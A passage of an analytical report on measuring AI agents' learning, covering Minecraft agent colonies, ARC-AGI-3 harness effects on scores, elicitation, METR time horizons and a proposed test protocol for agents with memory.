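These readings mostly come from agents in trouble, so they are a poor guide to the average. Still, the colony's early food supply was clearly small. Ada's plan listed six confirmed starter wheat plants. At three wheat per loaf, one harvest would have made two loaves and restored 10 points of hunger in total among 50 agents. One cow yields two pieces of beef on average, which restore 16 points once cooked, so a successful dawn hunt would have provided more food than the first harvest.

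#### The order to stop scouting

The colony had done some scouting by then. Ada's plan listed a forest to the east and a grove to the north-west, and Orla was at the edge of that grove during the rescue. Orla may have gone there because of the plan, which would mean it was using the record, or it may have been the scout that first reported the grove. The time of the first report would distinguish the two.

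After the third night, Ada ordered the colony to stop "optional bulk excavation/building and distant scouting" and to stay idle in closed, lit shelters until Ada assigned short tasks. The colony was now to get its food from crops and fishing, and Ada listed one verified fishing rod.

### Was the growing caution learning?

Of the run's 34 deaths, 22 happened in the first 20 minutes. Y Combinator concludes that these deaths permanently made the agents more cautious. The drop in the death rate, from 66 an hour to 4.5 an hour for the rest of the run, is consistent with that conclusion. The harness also added a line to a shared death log whenever an agent died, which gave the experience a way to persist.

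But hunger could also explain the order to stop scouting. Ada's stated reason in the memo was a "hungry workforce", not monsters, and hunger would have been a reason to stay in even if nobody had died on the first night. The 50 agents also followed one leader and read the same files. If Ada's orders caused most of the change, the run contains one example of growing caution rather than 50.

The fall in deaths doesn't show that the agents got better at surviving danger, because they also spent less time in it. If, to use invented figures, they spent 500 agent-minutes outdoors on the first night and 273 during the rest of the run, the 22 and 12 deaths would work out to about one every 23 minutes outdoors in both periods. The agents would have gone out less without coping any better outside. Staying in can itself be learned, but it is a different skill from fighting or escaping a zombie.

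A deletion test like the one on the Eko agents could show whether the first night caused the caution. Researchers would copy the colony's memory and shared files at dawn, erase every mention of deaths from half the copies, and start a new colony from each copy. If only the colonies with unedited copies stayed indoors, the record of deaths would be the cause. Each colony would count as one observation, however many agents lived in it.

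Y Combinator has also run a colony of 25 agents on another model, GPT-6.1 Terra. That colony can't serve as the comparison group because both the model and the number of agents are different.

### Caution when death costs little

According to Y Combinator, an agent that died in this world lost only what it was carrying. Dying could even help a hungry agent. One cooked cod restores 5 points, so Lorcan's ration would have raised its hunger bar from 3 to 8. If Lorcan had put its belongings in a chest and died, it would have returned with 20 hunger points and full health.

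Agents with nothing to lose were therefore the best candidates for distant scouting. Even if most of them died, one that found a herd could have fed many others. The order kept them indoors instead, which saved food in the short term because a Minecraft player that stands still hardly gets hungrier. But it also prevented one way of ending the shortage, and the colony spent the run rationing food in crowded shelters.

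The DeepMind agents made more use of the fact that dying set them back little. Seventeen and a half hours into the run, the dragon got stuck, and all four agents killed themselves within six minutes so that the empty End would reset. They died 24 times as often per agent-hour as the Civ50 agents and still reached their goal. This doesn't prove that the Civ50 agents would have done better by taking more risks, because the two groups had different models, worlds and goals, and the DeepMind agents had to enter far more dangerous places.

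The goals may also justify different attitudes to death. A team that has to kill a dragon can treat a death as lost time, but a civilisation whose hungry members die on purpose is hardly thriving, and the Civ50 agents may have seen their goal this way. If designers want to test whether agents learn useful caution, they should give death a clear penalty, such as removing a dead agent for the rest of the run, and state it in the prompt.

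### The two runs side by side

| | DeepMind run | Civ50 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal given | Kill the Ender Dragon | "Build a thriving civilization" |
| Tools given | Mineflayer with pathfinding, chat, private and shared memory, tools for software work including web search | A new harness built on Mineflayer's tools, scripts, direct messages, a directory and a shared computer |
| Likely recall | Recipes, the route to the dragon, low shelters for ender pearls, finding the stronghold with two throws | Recipes, farming, the effect of hunger on healing, the idea of ledgers and permits |
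| Retained experience | Coordinates, rules for the dragon fight, helper functions that all four agents used | Coordinates, the death log, the ration ledger, rules for handing out food |
| Evidence of improvement | The team eventually won, and reused code heavily; no team without notes for comparison | Fewer deaths, but also less time at risk; no colony without memory of the first night |

Members of both groups shared what they found out, which can save a group many repeated failures. Agents did not always do this in the same project's matches of Bed Wars, a Minecraft game in which teams attack each other's beds. 快科技 reports that a faulty tool prevented the players from breaking blocks. The agents on GPT-6.1 Sol diagnosed the problem and shared a workaround with their team, while some of the agents on Claude Opus 5.5 concluded that the blocks were unbreakable and gave up. The Eko agent that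 gave up on jumping made the same kind of mistake.

### The sceptics' case

Four copies of a leading model finished Minecraft on Easy difficulty in 27 hours, or 109 agent-hours in total, with 605 deaths. A sceptic may be unimpressed, since children also finish the game. Faldor and colleagues cite a median of 45 hours for human players to complete the main story.

The comparison with children is unfair in both directions. Mineflayer gave the agents the exact position of surrounding blocks, even behind solid rock, and the dragon's internal state, while the pathfinding add-on planned their routes. A child has to do all this by eye. But the agents had to write a program for every action and could not watch what happened while it ran, and a child can often ask a friend or look up a video. The defenders' best reply is that a task that is easy for children can still be hard for software, and that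 the run tested whether coding agents could pursue one goal for more than a day, through thousands of dependent steps.

The objection is stronger against claims about learning. A child who has finished the game once will usually finish it faster the next time, but DeepMind has not reported a second run that started with the notes from the first.

Sceptics can also say that the agents already knew the game. Faldor and colleagues agree, and write that the run tests whether an agent can turn that knowledge into working programs and teamwork, "not whether it can play a game it has never seen". This is a good defence of the run as a test of ability, but it means they can't claim that the agents discovered how to play.

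Persistence clearly helped the team, which died 605 times without being stopped, but it is hard to believe that any system would eventually win with that many lives. The team had to make and carry twelve Eyes of Ender, find a room 1.3 km away and destroy ten crystals before it could kill the dragon. Testing a weaker model with the same harness and number of lives would show how much persistence can achieve.

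Other systems have also killed the dragon, which makes DeepMind's success look less like a fluke. Faldor and colleagues mention a single Claude Opus 5 agent that killed it on Normal difficulty. That agent had 37 high-level Minecraft tools, so its designers supplied more of the actions. A second project killed the dragon in a fixed world on Peaceful difficulty, where players do not go hungry, so that win does not show whether the system could find food.

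The opposite complaint about Civ50 is that its agents did badly at something a group of children would have enjoyed. 快科技 calls the run a failure. One reply is that the goal was vague because nobody had defined what would count as thriving. Another is that agents in a failed colony can still show successful skills. These agents kept records, shared a kitchen and distributed at least some cooked food, though the designers hadn't specifically asked them to do any of these things. The colony still went hungry, and any claim that its agents learned to hunt would need evidence of at least one confirmed kill.

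## What this changes in measuring an AI system's capabilities

A one-hour test of an agent that starts in an unfamiliar world with an empty memory file shows what the agent can do in its first hour. It may be a poor guide to what the same agent can do a week later, when it has its own notes and programs. The six Eko agents that worked out why a jump boosts a throw did so between their fifth and twenty-third hours, so a four-hour test would have missed all six discoveries.

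A familiar game can lead an evaluator to make the opposite error and overestimate how fast an agent learns. If an agent cooks beef on its first morning in Minecraft, the evaluator may expect it to learn as fast in a world that nobody has written guides for, where it may be slower.

Both errors come from treating a score as a property of the model alone. An evaluator should report four things with every score:

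- Model: the exact version and how much reasoning it was set to do.
- Harness: the prompts, the tools, and how much of its own earlier work the model receives back at each step.
- Memory: what the agent had kept from earlier activity when the test began, and what it could save during the test.
- Time: the limit on hours, actions or tokens, including any exploration before the test.

### ARC-AGI-3, a test built on unfamiliar games

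In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by skill-acquisition efficiency, which *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) summarises as how efficiently a system acquires skill on tasks it was not prepared for. By this standard, an agent that learns to feed itself after trying three wrong plants does better than one that tries thirty, even if both end up equally well fed.

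The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a benchmark based on this idea in March 2026. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 small games, 25 of them public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and makes one move at a time by pressing a key or selecting a cell. The prompt includes "Your goal is to win", but the player has to find out what winning means in each game.

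The designers tried to make recall useless by leaving out letters, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked whether one program could solve two of the games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

The score depends on how many moves the agent needs to complete a level, compared with a typical person who completed it:

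**level score = (human moves / agent moves)²**

If a person needs 10 moves and the agent needs 20, the agent scores 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for using fewer moves than the person. Reasoning between moves is not penalized, so the score measures how much experience of the game the agent needs, not how much computation.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game only if at least two of them completed every level. "Humans can solve 100%" therefore means that some people can beat each game, not that a typical person can beat them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

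At launch, the best of four leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%.

### One model, two scores

OpenAI looked into why a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8% on the private games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. When the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

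OpenAI changed both settings in its own harness, which kept the reasoning and summarised long conversations instead of cutting them (compaction). GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the model and games were the same in both conditions, so this is good evidence that the original harness understated what the model could learn.

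According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. ARC Prize now publishes two kinds of result. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward its own notes. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own methods for managing context, such as retained reasoning and compaction.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
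|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

The GPT-6 Astra scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and most of the others come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 is from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the harness, but the score is too high to have come from the standard one.

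GPT-6.2 Astra can evidently learn the games, since it scored 100% with the adapter. It scored 30 points lower on the Standard harness, probably because deciding what to write down is difficult. GPT-6 Astra's results support this. Across reasoning effort settings, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the Standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. The adapter runs also cost less, at $17,000 to $23,000 each compared with $26,000 to $50,000 on the Standard harness.

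The harness even changes which model comes first. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the Standard harness and trails it by 2 with the adapters. The adapter score is more useful for choosing a product, because it is closer to how people will use the model. The standard score is better for comparing how well models keep their own notes.

Mixing scores from the Standard harness and the adapter exaggerates progress. ARC Prize's results list shows OpenAI's models rising from 7.8% in July to almost 100% in September, but the July score comes from the Standard harness and the September score from the adapter. On the Standard harness alone, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

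### What a perfect score leaves open

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It is therefore no longer reasonable to assume that a leading agent could not have discovered a rule quickly. Whether an agent discovered a rule in a particular Minecraft run still depends on what its model had already learned.

An unfamiliar test can also become familiar through training. In the two earlier ARC benchmarks, each number in a grid stood for a colour. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on one of these puzzles, the prompt contained only numbers, but the model's reasoning included the right colours, such as green for 3. The foundation concluded that its puzzles were well represented in the training data. It made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones to reduce this problem. Training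 on similar games could still improve a model's score, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the related concern that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

ARC-AGI-3 also measures learning within a single game, not what an agent retains from week to week. The agent in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) comes a little closer to long-term memory, because it saves confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files that remain available when its context runs out. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition, using a compressed open model on one graphics card. Frieder credits a combination of design and training choices for the result, so the score doesn't show how much the files contributed.

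These sources treat memory mainly as a way to finish the current task. OpenAI recommends evaluations that use the same context settings as its products, and ARC Prize reports results with and without those settings. Neither approach covers an agent that starts with a month of notes.

### Able to find a tool, but not looking for one

A model may be able to do something and still not do it unless someone suggests it. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues point out that most benchmarks of tool use can't detect this, because they supply the tool or explain how to make it. As a parallel, they cite bird species that don't use tools in the wild but have invented them in captivity. A biologist who had watched these species only in the wild would have concluded that they lacked the ability.

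Elicitation is the prompting, tools and time that an evaluator supplies to bring out what a model can do. In the long division experiment, the largest Qwen3.5 model's chance of finding the working tool rose from 0.02 to 0.60 when it was told in a sentence that one of the tools worked. The sentence prompted the model to look without making it more capable.

Repeating a test without such a sentence is a poor substitute for including one. If an agent has a 2% chance of looking for the tool on each attempt, there is a 67% chance that it never looks in 20 attempts (0.98²⁰). If it has a 60% chance, 20 failures would be almost impossible. Even without assumptions about the agent, 20 failures in 20 attempts are consistent with a success rate of up to 17%, using a two-sided 95% confidence interval.

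One verified success shows that a system has a capability, while failures show only that it didn't appear under the conditions tested. Before concluding that a capability is absent, an evaluator should at least tell the agent that a solution exists, let it keep its reasoning and notes, and give it more time. It also helps to check whether the agent can read the observations properly. To test this, *DiG-bench* (2026) moved the logic of five ARC-AGI-3 games from grids into short strings of text.

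Elicitation can also give the model the answer. Researchers hired by the ARC Prize Foundation built harnesses around a few of the public games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with and without it. The first result shows that the model could carry out a good strategy, but not that it could find one. An evaluator should therefore report scores with and without help, and list the help in the harness audit.

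The score with help matters more than the score without it when the question is what a determined user could get the system to do. But it can't support the claim that the agent learned to cook uninstructed if it depends on a hint about cooking.

### Time horizons and consistent performance

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

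The 27 hours are human working time, not the agent's running time. The measure also depends on the tasks. When METR (2026) changed its task set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed.

Models do less well on tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. This matters for agents that choose their own goals, because deciding what is worth practising also takes judgement.

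A time horizon doesn't measure what an agent retains. Two agents with the same horizon could perform very differently in their second week on a job if only one kept useful notes.

Success half the time is also a low standard for survival. An agent that finds food on 90% of days has a 35% chance of finding it ten days in a row. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a horizon at 99% success would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

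Memory can also make an agent less reliable, since a false note may cause the same failure every time. A test of an agent with memory should therefore report its worst results as well as its average.

### A test protocol for agents with memory

The following protocol combines the checks for a claim about learning with the points about elicitation and consistency.

1. Audit the harness. List every prompt, command, hint and success check that bears on the skill. Ask the model what it already knows about the world, and change the rules if it knows too much.
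2. Score a fresh agent. Give it an empty memory and run it on test tasks that the experienced agents will also face. Run it again with a sentence saying that a solution exists, to separate ability from inclination.
3. Allow free exploration. Start several agents with empty memories, without a task and without access to one another or to the test. Save a copy of each agent's memory every few hours.
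4. Score again on held-out tasks. Use new places with the same rules, and keep the model, harness and time limit the same as for the fresh agent.
5. Delete stored items. Remove one piece of knowledge from every file where it appears and repeat the test. In another copy, remove an unrelated note of similar length, to check whether editing the memory does damage in itself.
6. Repeat across runs and report the spread. Count each exploration as one observation, however many test trials follow it, and publish every agent's score.

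An evaluator who reads the agents' notes before choosing the test tasks can easily favour tasks that the notes happen to help with.

### The protocol on a foraging task

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent lives on an island with renamed plants and animals. The most filling food is a root that makes the agent ill when eaten raw but is safe after soaking in water. Each trial takes place on a new island and lasts 20 minutes. The score is the food value of what the agent eats, minus a penalty for illness. An agent needs 30 points to stay fed.

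Six agents explore for 30 hours each. Every score in the table is an average of five trials. Each experienced agent plays the same five islands as the fresh agent in its row.

| Agent | Fresh | Fresh, with a hint | After 30 hours | Key note deleted | Unrelated note deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | 33 | 44 | 26 | 43 |
| B | 18 | 28 | 39 | 21 | 40 |
| C | 22 | 34 | 25 | no such note | not run |
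| D | 20 | 31 | 47 | 24 | 46 |
| E | 21 | 32 | 15 | 22 | not run |
| F | 18 | 28 | 40 | 21 | 39 |
| Average | 20 | 31 | 35 | | |

Testing only fresh agents would have given a score of 20 and led evaluators to conclude that this system can't feed itself. The hint "Some food here needs preparing" raised the average to 31, just above what an agent needs, so fresh agents could often work out the soaking but rarely tried it unprompted.

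Experience raised the average from 20 to 35. The six gains are 23, 21, 3, 27, −6 and 22 points, with a standard deviation of 13.3. The 95% confidence interval for the average gain is:

**15 ± 2.57 × 13.3 / √6 = 15 ± 14**

The 95% confidence interval, calculated with the standard multiplier of 2.57 for six observations, runs from 1 to 29 points. Experience probably helped, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

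The average is also misleading because no agent gained close to 15 points. Agents A, B, D and F learned to soak the root and gained more than 20 points each. Agent C never tried soaking it. Agent E ate the root raw, fell ill and wrote down that all plants on the islands are poisonous, so it did worse than a fresh agent.

For the four agents that learned to soak the root, deleting the note about soaking lowered their average score from 42.5 to 23, while deleting an unrelated note lowered it only to 42. The note about soaking therefore accounted for most of their gain. Deleting Agent E's false belief raised its score from 15 to 22, about the level of a fresh agent.

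An evaluator could then report that four of six agents learned to prepare the root without instruction, and that the skill carried over to new islands through their stored notes. This claim covers the agents that were not given the hint, provided the harness audit found no other mention of preparing food. Agent D's 47 points are more relevant to what the system might become capable of, while Agent E's 15 are more relevant to anyone who plans to rely on it.

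### Whether the extra testing is worth the cost

The plain test of fresh agents takes 30 trials, or 10 agent-hours. The full protocol takes 225 agent-hours:

| Part of the protocol | Agent-hours |
|---|---|
| Fresh agents, plain prompt | 10 |
| Fresh agents, with the hint | 10 |
| Free exploration | 180 |
| Experienced agents | 10 |
| Deletions | 15 |

Up to the win, the tokens for DeepMind's Minecraft run cost about $9.50 per agent-hour at the standard rate. At that price, the plain test would cost $95 in tokens and the full protocol about $2,150, which is about an eighth of the cost of the cheapest GPT-6 Astra run that ARC Prize lists for ARC-AGI-3. Staff time would probably cost more than the tokens, since someone has to build the unfamiliar world, audit the harness and find every copy of a note.

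Exploration accounts for 80% of the agent-hours, so leaving out the hint or the deletions would save little time. The hint is especially worth including because it takes 10 agent-hours and shows whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or a failure to look.

An evaluator could also test the copies of the memory files saved at the tenth hour, which would add only 10 agent-hours and show how quickly the agents learned. If scores were still rising at 30 hours, the evaluator could infer little from the final result about where they would level off, and could not use it as an upper limit for an agent that will run for months.

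Running twelve explorations instead of six would shrink the margin of error from about 14 points to 8 if the spread stayed the same, but exploration alone would take 360 agent-hours.

The plain test is enough for a product that starts every session with an empty memory and stops after an hour, but not for an agent that will keep notes for weeks, especially if a low score would serve as evidence that the agent can't do something dangerous. For such an agent, it makes sense to start by testing it fresh and with the hint. If it shows the capability in either test, the evaluator can stop, because more experience would not change the answer. If it shows the capability in neither, exploration is the part of the protocol most likely to change the conclusion.
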